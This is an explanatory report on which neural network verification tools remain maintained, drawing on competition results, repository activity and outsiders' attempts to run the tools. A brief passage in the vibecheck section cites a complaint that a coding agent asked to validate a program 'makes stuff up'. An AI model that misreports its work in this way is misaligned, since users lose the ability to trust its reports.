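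The project also depended heavily on one contributor. An earlier snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification*, lists 1,094 commits by 46 people, but judging by its score for how widely the work is shared, one person made about half of them. The page covers an old copy of the Python package, released only around 2021. The current package is maraboupy, which its PyPI page recommended in November 2024 as the normal way to install Marabou. Someone who found only the old copy could easily conclude that the project had stopped.

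Wu had left Stanford for Amherst College by the end of 2024, according to the affiliations in that year's competition report by Brix and colleagues. The 2025 and 2026 reports also list Wu at VMware Research. Marabou last entered the competition in the year Wu moved. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody on the team has said that Marabou stopped competing because of the move.

People still used Marabou in 2026. Isac, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, taught it at a workshop that July, gave working installation commands and described it as mature, though with outdated documentation for the Python interface. The same month, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested a new way of choosing which neuron to split, built on "the most recent version of Marabou", and *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) added a related method to both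 Marabou and α,β-CROWN. This work suggests that Marabou still compiled.

However, none of this is a release or a merged fix, which are what count as maintenance once a tool has left the competition. Researchers can extend a private copy for years without changing the public one. As of late 2026, Marabou is in active use, but its maintenance is unconfirmed. The date of the last merged change in its public repository would settle the question and is worth checking before relying on the tool.

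### PyRAT, the institute's tool

PyRAT comes from CEA-List, part of France's public atomic and alternative energies commission, and its team has been more stable than the university teams. Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann and Tristan Le Gall wrote the 2024 paper about the tool, entered the 2025 competition and were all on the team again in 2026. By then Lehmann had moved to OCamlPro, a French software company, but still worked on PyRAT. Serge Durand, one of two new members in 2026, had written a paper with Lemesle in 2022 on the heuristic PyRAT uses to split inputs.

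The competition reports don't state whether these are permanent posts. They name a student lead and a supervisor for α,β-CROWN but not for this tool, which fits a team of staff researchers but doesn't establish that it is one. The record does show that at least three people have known the code for several years, which is more than most academic verifiers have.

PyRAT's developers have also kept it competitive. It took third place in 2025 on a machine without a GPU and again in 2026 on a machine with one. In 2026 it solved 2,679 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, and the organisers listed no wrong answers for it.

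In 2025 the team wrote that PyRAT maintains floating-point soundness, meaning that its proofs take rounding into account. In 2026, when the hardware changed, the team limited this claim to runs on a CPU. PyRAT could use the GPU on the competition machine, so its score may not apply to runs with the stronger guarantee.

Because the source code is closed, only CEA-List can repair the tool. The free academic licence allows research, but a company would need different terms. If CEA-List ended the project, users could keep running their last copy but could not port it to a new version of Python. Marabou's BSD licence lets anyone repair it, but no institution has committed to doing so. That risk is probably easier for a company to manage, because it can hire someone to do the work.

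### NNV and its Python successor

Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University opened the repository for NNV on 20 August 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Network Verification Software Tool*. The three main papers on the tool have different first authors, Hoang-Dung Tran (2020), Diego Manzanas Lopez (2023) and Anne Tumlin (2026), but Johnson is the last author of all three. Manzanas Lopez and Navid Hashemi were on the competition team in 2025, and Tumlin and Ben Wooding had replaced them by 2026. Samuel Sasaki was on the team in both years.

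NNV is still maintained. It has had regular releases, 14 by March 2025, the latest on 24 January that year, according to RepositoryStats' *verivital / nnv*. Ecosyste.ms recorded new code on 22 January 2026, the same day it took its snapshot, and the group entered a newer version that summer. The third version, NNV3, can also verify graph neural networks and video classifiers and check the effects of small changes to a network's weights.

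Even so, the group has started again with n2v, a new Python implementation that works directly with PyTorch and first competed in 2026. The same four people entered both tools. They say they rewrote the tool to make adoption easier for machine-learning and verification researchers, few of whom work in MATLAB. n2v also runs without a commercial licence. The group gives no sign that NNV had become too hard to repair.

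The two tools ran on the same type of machine, so the 2026 results show roughly what the group has gained and lost so far:

| 2026 result | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|
| Score, regular track | 1149.5 | 984.5 |
| Score, extended track | 271.3 | 178.0 |
| Instances solved, regular track | 1,991 | 1,677 |
| of which proved (unsat) | 1,028 | 632 |
| of which counterexamples (sat) | 963 | 1,045 |
| ACAS Xu instances solved, of 186 | 177 | 118 |
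| Start-up time | 8.2 s | 4.1 s |

n2v's score in the regular track was 14% lower, but this understates the difference for anyone who needs proofs. It found more counterexamples than NNV and proved only about three-fifths as many properties. Part of the reason may be that n2v looks for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, while NNV tries a fixed number of simulated inputs. n2v isn't behind everywhere. On a set of image classifiers from the CORA team it proved 19 properties and NNV none, whereas on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark NNV proved 93 and n2v none.

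Both tools include conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Some of their unsat answers may therefore not be strict proofs, and the published totals do not count those answers separately.

NNV has had eight years of development, but n2v uses a more convenient language. NNV is the safer choice for now, at least for someone with a MATLAB licence. It is unclear how long the same four people will maintain both tools. NNV is in the group's shared account, but n2v is in Sasaki's personal one, so a successor would have to take over the n2v repository or copy it.

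### nnenum and vibecheck

Stanley Bak, now at Stony Brook University, was the sole author of the 2021 paper describing nnenum. The tool represents the values that a layer can produce as a *star set*, which consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear constraints. A linear layer changes only c and the vectors v. When a ReLU could be active or inactive, nnenum can either split the set in two by adding one constraint to each half, which keeps the result exact, or cover it with a single larger set, which is faster but less precise.

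Students now do much of the upkeep of nnenum. Ali Arjomandbigdeli entered it in the competition in 2025 from a repository in his own account, with Bak as supervisor. In 2026 Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson entered it with Bak from Wehbe's account. Their work has kept the tool running, but it fell from sixth place to eleventh, and the organisers counted 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

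Wehbe and Bak also entered vibecheck that year, and it placed second. They had written it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

| 2026 result | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, regular track | 2344.0 | 2278.6 | 489.3 |
| Instances solved, of 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,378 |
| of which proved (unsat) | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
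| of which counterexamples (sat) | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | 1 | none listed | 58 |
| Start-up time | 5.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

vibecheck solved 92% of the instances, against 94% for α,β-CROWN, and in the extended track it scored 574.0 against 600.0. Unlike nnenum it uses a GPU, which accounts for some of its lead over the older tool.

Most of its methods, including bound propagation, star sets, MILP solving and slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN, come from published work. It also uses *zonotopes*, sets in which every value is a combination of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. For the toy network, a zonotope would capture that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂ and so cannot both equal 2, which separate intervals do not capture. The only part Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new" is a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU.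 Their entry lists Gurobi as a requirement, but the organisers' summary table lists no external licence for the tool.

#### How far the benchmarks guided it

A coding agent works best when it can test each change and immediately see whether it helped. The competition supplies almost everything needed for this: thousands of problems in a standard format, other tools' answers from earlier years, and public scoring scripts. An agent could repeatedly run the problems, find the failures and revise the code. Bak has also helped organise the competition for years and knows the benchmarks unusually well. The entry does not state how much of the work was done this way, but refers readers to Bak's July 2026 blog post about the development process, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

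The results rule out the simplest worry, that vibecheck does well only on problems from past years. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition first supported in 2026, so earlier editions could not have used them in that form. vibecheck lost 26 points in the whole track, so it averaged at least 93.5 out of 100 on those four benchmarks, even if it lost all 26 points there.

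vibecheck did less well on a new benchmark in the regular track. Konstantin Kaulen built the benchmark from image classifiers that are hard to verify, choosing properties by how long α,β-CROWN took on them and including some on which it timed out. vibecheck solved 33 of the 60 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 38, and no other tool solved more than 20. The top two found the same number of counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved five more properties.

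However, teams could tune their tools to all of these benchmarks before the deadline, and the competition does not test the tools on networks that their developers had never seen. This is true of every entrant, but it matters more for vibecheck because α,β-CROWN has also had years of use outside competitions.

#### Who understands the code

Wehbe and Bak themselves use the word "vibe-coded", which can mean very different things. The programmer Simon Willison, in a passage quoted by Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, reserves it for code that nobody has properly reviewed. If someone has read the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to another person, Willison regards it as ordinary software development, even if a language model wrote it. The competition entry does not state whether anyone reviewed vibecheck this thoroughly. Bak has written verifiers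 for years and could presumably review one, but two months is not long for two people to read a program that combines six techniques.

*Position* (Mitchell and Shaaban, 2025) reports that developers interviewed or surveyed about vibe coding complain of accumulating technical debt, security problems and code that changes constantly before it works. It attributes these problems to language models losing track of requirements as they accumulate. Models have improved a good deal since then, and vibecheck's second place in the competition is hard to reconcile with chaotic code. But technical debt shows when someone has to change a program a year or two later, and nobody has had to do that with vibecheck yet.

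Unsat answers raise a more specific concern. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) lists the evidence that different techniques give for a program's correctness. He says that agents based on language models give counterexamples and explanations, but that their weakness is that the agent "makes stuff up". As an example, he includes his own complaint to an agent that he had asked to build a program and actually validate it. The program's own demonstration then gave unexpected output.

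The organisers check counterexamples, which would quickly expose a mistake of that kind in the counterexample search, but a mistake in the bounds could go unnoticed. They can mark an unsat answer as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample to it, so "none listed" means that no competitor refuted any of vibecheck's 1,947 proofs. Because many tools were searching, this is real evidence that the proofs are correct, though it is weaker where counterexamples are hard to find. Agreement with α,β-CROWN also adds less evidence than agreement with an unrelated method would, because the two tools share several techniques.

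#### Replacing a verifier or repairing it

Stony Brook researchers repaired an old verifier and wrote a new one in the same year, and two people worked on both. The repaired tool solved 1,378 instances and the new one solved 3,108. If the aim is a fast, general verifier, two months with a coding agent were better spent on writing a new one. Losing an abandoned verifier's code matters less if a competent group can write something better over a summer.

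Finishing in two months depended on advantages that other groups may lack: Bak already had more than five years' experience with nnenum, the methods were in published papers, and the benchmarks were ready. The two months don't include that earlier work, and the entry gives neither the hours worked nor the price of the model. It would also be useful to know how much the same agent could have improved nnenum's existing code in that time, since it might have fixed most of the faults with far less effort.

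Many users don't need a faster verifier. nnenum solved all 62 instances of the benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft equipment, as did vibecheck and α,β-CROWN. A company that had used nnenum for such a network would need it to keep installing and giving the same answers, and a small repair is enough for that. If the company switched to a new verifier, it would have to rerun every proof, explain any answer that differed and build trust in the tool from the beginning. A new verifier also cannot reproduce the results of an old paper, because that requires the original program.

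Faster rewriting could also make maintenance worse. A group that can produce a stronger tool in two months has even less reason to maintain last year's. Users could then get a series of excellent verifiers that are all too new for anyone to have found their faults.

### What the survivors have in common

In each of the five projects, at least one experienced person has stayed while others came and went. Zhang, Johnson and Bak have stayed as heads of university groups, Katz and Barrett worked on Marabou from Reluplex to version 2.0, and Lemesle has been on every recent PyRAT team. The university projects have also had newcomers to take over the work.

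Steady funding is a plausible third factor, but it is hard to confirm. Ladner and colleagues thank the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation, but don't say which grant supported which tool. A public institute supports PyRAT, though its budget for the tool isn't published.

These five tools are included because they survived, so they are not evidence that these advantages kept them alive. Other groups with the same advantages have seen their tools disappear. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab had established researchers and enough money to sponsor the competition, but its verifier MN-BaB entered only once. Testing the explanation would require comparing how often groups with and without a long-serving adviser abandon their tools.

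A verifier's success may also help it gain a team, since a winning tool makes it easier to attract students and grants. α,β-CROWN won its first competition while Zhang was still at Carnegie Mellon, before there was a team at Illinois. None of the five has yet had to continue without its senior people, and α,β-CROWN moved with Zhang when he changed universities.

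## Verifiers whose development stopped

VeriNet, ERAN and OVAL all came from established university groups and finished in the top three of the competition in 2021, but none has entered it since 2022.

The table uses the earlier definition of a stopped tool, including its two-year limit. "Probably stopped" means that the known evidence suggests development has stopped, but the date of the last code change is unconfirmed.

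| Tool | First paper or release | Latest dated activity | Last competition entry | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 2017 | Paper, 2017 | Never entered | Probably stopped |
| ReluVal, Neurify | 2018 | Papers, 2018 | Never entered | Probably stopped |
| ERAN | 2018 | Paper, 2022 | 2021 | Probably stopped |
| OVAL | 2018 | Competition, 2021 | 2021 | Probably stopped |
| VeriNet | 2020 | Repository update, about mid-2023 | 2022 | Open-source version declared outdated; main version probably stopped |
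| MN-BaB | 2022 | Competition, 2022 | 2022 | Probably stopped |
| FastBATLLNN | 2022 | Competition, 2023 | 2023 | Probably stopped |
| DNNV | About the start of 2020 | Release, 2 August 2022 | Never entered | Stopped |
| DNNF | 2020 | Code change, 4 August 2022 | 2021 | Stopped |

### Planet, ReluVal and Neurify

Rüdiger Ehlers introduced Planet in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Planet adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the problem, then searches through the active and inactive cases of the ReLUs. In the toy network, Planet would be able to prove y < 3.5 before the search began by using the line z/2 + 1 from the earlier example.

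The developers of Vehicle note that Planet's instructions list its requirements only as packages for Ubuntu 17.04, which lost support in January 2018. Anyone installing Planet today has to find current equivalents or recreate the old system.

Planet's file format stayed in use after the verifier's development stopped. Oxford's verifier BaB reads it, and *verify nn*, a later tool based on the academic solver SCIP, uses a format modelled closely on it. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) connected 13 verifiers to a common interface. Connecting Planet took 437 lines of code, more than any other verifier, while BaB took only 89 because it could reuse Planet's translator.

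Shiqi Wang, Suman Jana and three colleagues developed ReluVal, and their 2018 paper appears in the reading list *Emerging Trends in Verification of Neural Networks*. ReluVal keeps each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, but it can replace a formula with a number when a ReLU may be either active or inactive. In the toy network, it would replace both ReLUs' upper bounds with 2, giving y ≤ 4, and would have to split the input region to prove the property. Neurify, from the same group later that year, uses the line z/2 + 1 as the upper bound instead and gets y ≤ 3 without splitting.

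Neurify was awkward to use on new problems because, as Shriver and colleagues explain, a user with a new kind of property had to write code for it and recompile the verifier.

There is good evidence that its authors moved to a newer tool, α,β-CROWN. Müller and colleagues list both Wang and Jana on the α,β-CROWN team in 2022, and Wang was first author of the β-CROWN paper. α,β-CROWN also bounds ReLUs with straight lines, so Wang and Jana could continue much the same research in a program that more people maintained.

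### ERAN and MN-BaB

The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich built ERAN in stages, adding DeepZ in 2018, DeepPoly in 2019 and a GPU version of DeepPoly in 2021. The newest paper in ERAN's README, from 2022, adds constraints that bound several neurons together. DeepPoly is mathematically equivalent to CROWN, which another group proposed at about the same time, so ERAN's central method is still in use inside α,β-CROWN.

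ERAN's README had no deprecation notice in April 2024. According to the README, researchers who want to compare their work with AI2, an older ETH tool, should use ERAN as the baseline instead. To install ERAN, they have to build several numerical libraries from source and install Gurobi 9.1.2.

The careers of two ERAN contributors help explain why work on it ended. Gagandeep Singh was first author of four of the eight papers in the README, which lists Singh's addresses at the University of Illinois and VMware rather than in Zurich. Mark Niklas Müller, the lead contact for ERAN, was working on MN-BaB by 2022. MN-BaB was effectively ERAN's successor, since it combined ERAN's constraints on groups of neurons with GPU bound propagation and branch and bound.

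MN-BaB entered the competition only once, in 2022. In that entry, its developers directed everyone who wasn't reproducing the results to the "up-to-date main repository", which suggests that they expected to keep working on it. By July 2026, the repositories at the top of the GitHub page of ETH Zurich's SRI Lab were for agents that use the proof language Lean and benchmarks for AI-written code. This is reasonable evidence that the lab changed subject, although it has 135 repositories and the top ones show only its most recent work.

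### OVAL

The Oxford group's 2018 paper on branch and bound (BaB), by Rudy Bunel, M. Pawan Kumar and three others, helped establish the method in neural network verification. The α,β-CROWN team still cites it for that method in the report by Ladner and colleagues. The group entered its later framework, OVAL, in the competition in 2020 and 2021.

A set of test problems from the group, OVAL21, stayed in use after the verifier left. Many older benchmarks used the same size of disturbance for every image, which made some properties trivial and others hopeless. The OVAL team chose a separate size ε for each image. One search found the largest ε at which a standard attack still failed to find a counterexample, and another found the smallest ε at which simple bounds could no longer prove the property. Calling the smaller result ε_lb and the larger ε_ub, the team then set

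ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub

This is in the range where neither simple method settles the question. The competition scored OVAL21 in 2022, and a 2026 benchmark still used some of OVAL21's problems to build harder ones.

It is less clear why OVAL itself stopped. Bunel and Kumar later worked with Alessio Lomuscio, a co-author of VeriNet, and others on training networks whose robustness is easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen used their training method for a 2026 competition benchmark. The later research is consistent with a move from verifying networks to training them, but none of these researchers has given that as the reason OVAL stopped.

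### VeriNet and Safe Intelligence

VeriNet began as a postgraduate project at Imperial College London in 2018–19, written up as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) then published a paper with the same title. Like ReluVal, VeriNet propagates formulas through the network. It also uses the LP solver's failed counterexamples as starting points to search for real ones. SAIL (2020), the Imperial lab that developed VeriNet, reported that VeriNet and the lab's other entry, Venus, were among the best tools on several benchmarks in the first competition.

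Public access to VeriNet then worsened. The 2022 competition entry links to an old version, and according to the entry, the version used in the competition "is not public". A separate repository, vas-group-imperial's *VeriNet Open Source*, has three commits, no releases and a notice that its code is outdated and unsuitable for benchmarking. The notice directs readers to the main VeriNet repository.

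The lab may have removed VeriNet's main repository or made it private. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* dates the repository's last recorded update to about mid-2023. In July 2024, the lab's GitHub page, still under the lab's old name, Verification of Autonomous Systems Research Group, showed the outdated version but not the main one. In December 2026, SAIL's *Software* listed Venus but not VeriNet.

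The work may have moved to a company. Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence in 2021 and is its chief technology officer, according to the profile accompanying Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*. Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* reports that the company's platform uses verification techniques from Lomuscio's department. The dates are consistent with such a move, since the VeriNet team kept its competition version private the year after the company was founded.

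That links one of VeriNet's two authors to the company, but it doesn't show that VeriNet's code went there. A link through Patrick Henriksen, the first author, is unconfirmed. The company's team page, *Making AI safe and secure*, lists Panagiotis Kouvaros, who co-authored the papers behind Venus. Venus is still on the lab's public list, so a developer's move to the company doesn't always remove the tool from public view.

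The company's recent work also looks different from VeriNet. The same profile describes H²V, which tests a network's robustness to rotation, scaling and shifts by reducing the number of input dimensions and then optimising over the rest. The company has reported using H²V on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, though the method is sound only under stated conditions. Lomuscio was still at Imperial College London in August 2026, when the university's page *Alessio Lomuscio* listed neural network verification among his current research.

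### FastBATLLNN

FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, verifies only *two-level lattice* networks. These networks compute a set of linear functions of the input, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of those minimums:

N(x) = max_j min_{i ∈ S_j} (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The toy network has an especially simple version of this form, in which each group contains one function:

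y = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁)

On the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, none of the four functions exceeds 2, which proves y < 3.5, and even y < 2.5, without any splitting. With larger groups, FastBATLLNN has to go through the regions into which the linear functions divide the input space. For a fixed number of inputs, this takes time polynomial in the number of neurons, whereas general verifiers can take exponential time.

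The design that made FastBATLLNN so fast also meant it could enter only one benchmark. It came last overall in 2023 even with a full score on that benchmark, so its developers had little to gain in the rankings from another year's work.

All 13 tools in the 2026 competition took part in the lattice benchmark, so an engineer with a lattice network has other options, though they lack FastBATLLNN's guarantee on running time. The same Irvine researchers also wrote PeregriNN, a general verifier that last competed in 2022 and whose last recorded repository update was in about spring 2023. FastBATLLNN's narrow scope may therefore not fully explain why its development stopped.

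### DNNV, DNNF and Agate

DNNV is a tool for running neural network verifiers. David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer wrote it at the University of Virginia so that a user could state a property once and send it to any of 13 verifiers, many of which had their own file formats.

It first simplifies the network. For example, some verifiers cannot read batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each value using constants fixed during training. If the preceding layer computes Wx + b, and batch normalisation subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by γ and adds β, then DNNV can replace both layers with a single one whose weights and offset are

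W′ = (γ/σ)W and b′ = (γ/σ)(b − μ) + β

DNNV then rewrites the property in a form the chosen verifier accepts, runs the verifier and translates the answer back. If the answer is sat, it checks the counterexample by running the network.

DNNF, Shriver's companion tool, only searches for counterexamples. It adds layers to the network that label each output as a violation or not. For the toy property y < 3.5, the label is "violation" whenever y is at least 3.5. An ordinary adversarial attack, designed to make a classifier change its answer, can then search for an input that produces that label.

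Both projects depended on Shriver, who made 304 of DNNV's 321 commits (Ecosyste.ms, *dnnv*) and 119 of DNNF's 122 (Ecosyste.ms, *dnnf*). DNNV's last release was on 2 August 2022, and the last change to DNNF came two days later.

By about August 2025, DNNV had nine open issues. Only one dated from the previous year, and it had no replies. Nobody had proposed a code change in that year. DNNF had three open issues and no recent activity. Both projects meet the two-year test, though neither project's record includes a deprecation notice.

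Shriver's GitHub profile gives his location as Pittsburgh, so he had probably left Virginia, and no one took over DNNV. The need for it was also shrinking, because the competition had made ONNX and VNN-LIB compulsory in 2021 and new verifiers increasingly supported both. Dwyer and Shriver stayed in the field, as Wang and Jana had, but DNNV did not benefit. Dwyer co-authored papers on NeuralSAT, and Shriver joined him and the NeuralSAT developers on a later paper about verifying networks in parts.

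In 2026 Shriver, now listed as unaffiliated, entered a new framework named Agate. It reuses the idea behind DNNF but combines the network and all parts of the property into one model. It then searches for a counterexample with an adversarial attack while trying to prove that none exists with interval bounds and input splitting, the method from the worked example at the start. Shriver describes Agate as an early implementation. It couldn't yet read strict inequalities or some operations whose output size depends on the input.

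Agate proved 254 properties in the regular track, but the organisers counted 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The penalties brought its score to zero. Shriver attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

The numbers are consistent with that explanation. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 valid counterexamples, so most or all of Agate's 955 could have been real ones that the bug made invalid. If all of them had been valid, Agate would have solved 1,209 instances, a respectable start for a one-person project. SobolBox solved 559 and nnenum solved 1,378.

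Agate counts as maintained because of this entry, but the public repository is a competition version, and Shriver provides the full source only on request. Treating Agate as a replacement for DNNV would be premature, especially since it too depends on one person.

### Did GPUs make the old tools obsolete?

The best tools in 2026 all combined GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound. Planet, ReluVal and Neurify came before the GPU-based tools and would have needed extensive changes to compete with them, which is a plausible reason their development stopped.

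A lack of GPU support doesn't explain the later departures. ERAN had a GPU version of DeepPoly, and both MN-BaB and VeriNet ran on GPU machines in 2022, when they came second and third. Nor does lacking GPU support always end a project, since nnenum has entered every competition without using a GPU. α,β-CROWN's lead may still have discouraged its rivals, because a lab that cannot win has less reason to spend another spring supporting new benchmarks, even if its tool works well.

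### Inactive or finished?

A repository with no recent changes may contain abandoned software or, as FastBATLLNN's second competition entry suggests, software that needs no changes. Automated maintenance ratings do not distinguish the two. In August 2025, an automated security check gave DNNF zero out of ten for maintenance because its repository had no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days.

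The check found 23 known vulnerabilities for DNNF, mostly in packages that the project may install. DNNV requires Python 3.9 or earlier, and security support for 3.9 ended in October 2025. Both tools may still run in an old environment, but organisations with strict security rules may not allow one.

Recent repository activity can also be misleading. Ecosyste.ms dates the last update to DNNV's repository well after its last release, but the only events it recorded in the year to about August 2025 were a new issue and the creation of a branch or tag, neither of which is a repair. Public dates also don't reflect private work. In 2022, VeriNet's developers had a newer version that was not public.

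### What is lost when a verifier stops

Researchers usually need a prototype only until their paper is published. Developers often stop work on tools throughout formal methods, the wider field of proving things about programs. Formal Methods Tools' *Not Maintained* (2025) includes BLAST, a once prominent verifier for C programs that has been unmaintained since 2012. Catalogues of such tools also lapse. Beyer reports that Yahoda's server is no longer reachable and that ProVerB, which covers 384 tools, had gone more than a year without an update. Archives preserved the data from both, which took far less effort than keeping the catalogues up to date.

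Current tools still use the main ideas from the stopped verifiers, including DeepPoly's bounds and BaB's splitting. Christopher Brix built Debona on the 2020 version of VeriNet. Maintaining ERAN or Neurify for another five years would have taken time from work that produced stronger verifiers.

Abandoned verifiers mainly cause problems for people who later need to compare a new method with an old one. If the old tool no longer runs, they can copy the results from its paper, but those results may depend on the machine used. For example, some of ERAN's methods give Gurobi a fixed time, one second by default, to tighten a bound. Gurobi gets further in that time on a faster processor, so ERAN may prove more properties. ERAN's developers warn that results vary with processor speed for this reason, so a count from 2019 could understate what the same code would prove on a current machine.

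Researchers can also run whatever version they find, which may be weaker than the one that earned the tool its reputation. VeriNet's open-source version disables GPU use because it conflicted with the way the program ran several processes at once, whereas the 2022 competition version used a GPU. DNNV includes a copy of VeriNet fixed to PyTorch 1.4, which was released in early 2020. A new verifier could easily beat either copy without being better than the VeriNet that came third in 2022. A tool's name may not identify the exact program used, either. For its comparison with Reluplex, *verify nn* used a copy modified by Bunel and colleagues.

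These problems add to a lack of common standards. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, argues that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from published comparisons without agreed evaluation methods. Careful comparisons also take time to publish. König, Bosman and colleagues submitted *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* in January 2023, and the journal published it in 2024. If reviewers ask for more experiments in the meantime, every tool in the comparison has to run again.

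Developers could prevent some of this harm by adding a few lines that name the last working version and the replacement tool. Imperial's notice on the open-source VeriNet at least warns people not to benchmark it. ERAN's README had no such warning in April 2024, almost two years after ERAN's lab entered MN-BaB in competition instead.

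## What happened when outsiders tried to run published verifiers

Release dates and README notices come from a verifier's own developers, and an outsider can't tell from them whether the program will run on a new network. Three groups have run or assessed other people's verifiers and published what they found: the DNNV developers at the University of Virginia, the developers of the specification language Vehicle, and a group at Leiden University that compares verifiers. None set out to count broken installations, so most of the evidence on failures is a by-product of other work.

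### The DNNV experiment

In 2021, Shriver and colleagues collected the 19 benchmarks that developers had used to test the 13 verifiers DNNV could run. They asked whether each verifier could run each benchmark out of the box. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs because some of the networks used activation functions that the verifier could not handle at all. Of the other 223 pairs, only 68 (30%) worked out of the box. Planet could run five of the 19 benchmarks, and nnenum could run one.

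The main obstacle was file formats:

| Verifier | Network format | How the user states a property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Its own NNET format | Hard-coded in the program |
| Neurify | A different NNET format | Hard-coded in the program |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly (all in ERAN) | Part of ONNX, or two ERAN formats | Python code |
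| Marabou | Part of ONNX, or Reluplex's format | Python code |
| nnenum | Part of ONNX | Python code |
| VeriNet | Part of ONNX, or Neurify's format | Python code |

A "hard-coded" property is part of the source code, so checking y < 3.5 on the toy network with Reluplex would require changing the program, as it would with Neurify. The separate formats also made benchmarks hard to share. Neurify had a promising benchmark based on DAVE, a network for self-driving cars, but according to Shriver and colleagues, no other verifier had used it because of its format.

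Even among verifiers that could read ONNX, operator support varied. ERAN supported 22 operators, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each.

With DNNV translating the network and the property, the number of working pairs rose from 68 to 166, or 74% of all pairs. Planet worked on 16 benchmarks instead of five, and nnenum on 13 instead of one. Part of the gain came from rewriting properties. For example, a user might require that whenever a clothing classifier predicts "coat", it scores "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". MIPVerify can't take that property directly, but DNNV can turn it into an equivalent robustness problem that MIPVerify accepts.

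The experiment measured only whether formats were compatible, so a pair counted as working even if the verifier would have run out of time. It did not measure how hard the verifiers were to install. Four of the 13 verifiers are also methods within ERAN, so one missing ERAN feature could count four times. The 30% figure no longer applies to newer verifiers, which mostly read ONNX and VNN-LIB, but it still describes older ones that nobody has updated.

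### Vehicle's list of candidates

*Vehicle* (2022) describes a compiler that turns one specification into queries for a verifier and then into code for a proof assistant, so that a result about the network can support a proof about the larger system. Its developers need a verifier that installs easily on other people's machines, so they looked at each candidate's engineering, including whether it had continuous integration, which reruns the tests after every change.

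A 2024 version of Vehicle's list covers 16 programs. Four had continuous integration: Marabou, DNNV, MIPVerify and nnenum. Ten had none, and the list doesn't record whether BaB or Planet did. CROWN did not list its dependencies. α,β-CROWN did, but it had no setup script and no package on PyPI, which helps explain why Vehicle's developers rejected it in April 2023. Without numbered versions, developers who build on a verifier can't require "version 2 or later". They have to pick one commit and hope it keeps working, as CAISAR's developers did with α,β-CROWN.

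In June 2026 Vehicle supported only Marabou, and its list still showed α,β-CROWN, CROWN and Reluplex as rejected. CROWN and Reluplex have successors, so only the rejection of α,β-CROWN still matters. The complaint about α,β-CROWN's compatibility looks dated, because the verifier entered every benchmark in 2026, including those written only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Those results don't show whether it now has proper releases, so the objection about releases may still be valid.

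Vehicle's developers rejected a verifier that has won six competitions and accepted one that last entered in 2024. They were judging how much work each would make for them, and a program with no releases can make a lot of work even if it is fast.

### The Leiden comparisons

König and colleagues wanted to know how verifiers perform when a practitioner uses them as released. They considered complete verifiers that DNNV supported or that had reached the competition's top five in 2021 or 2022. They reviewed 12 and ran eight.

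| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| ERAN | MN-BaB had superseded it |
| Planet | BaB had superseded it |
| Reluplex | Marabou had superseded it |
| MIPVerify | DNNV did not support local robustness for it |

None of these is a failed installation. The limit on MIPVerify is odd because DNNV was supposed to translate problems into robustness properties for it. The fault was probably in the wrapper rather than in MIPVerify.

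The eight verifiers ran on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each, and had an hour per problem. The main comparison used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time, together with runs at other sizes of disturbance. König and colleagues ran the five CPU verifiers through DNNV 0.4.8, on one core with 3 GB of memory. DNNV did not support the three GPU verifiers, so for those they used the original programs and recorded the exact commits. On ReLU networks, the CPU verifiers solved the following numbers of problems:

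| Verifier | MNIST digits, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10 photographs, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |

Neurify, which dates from 2018 and has probably had no development since, solved the most CIFAR-10 problems. The five verifiers together proved only 26 properties on those networks, so nearly all of Neurify's answers there were counterexamples. Someone had kept Neurify runnable, and it found counterexamples that newer verifiers missed.

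A verifier's list of supported features was a poor guide to which problems it could solve. Marabou accepts networks with max-pooling or sigmoid layers, but it solved only five of the 500 max-pooling problems and none of the 1,200 sigmoid ones. VeriNet solved 581 of the 600 sigmoid problems on MNIST.

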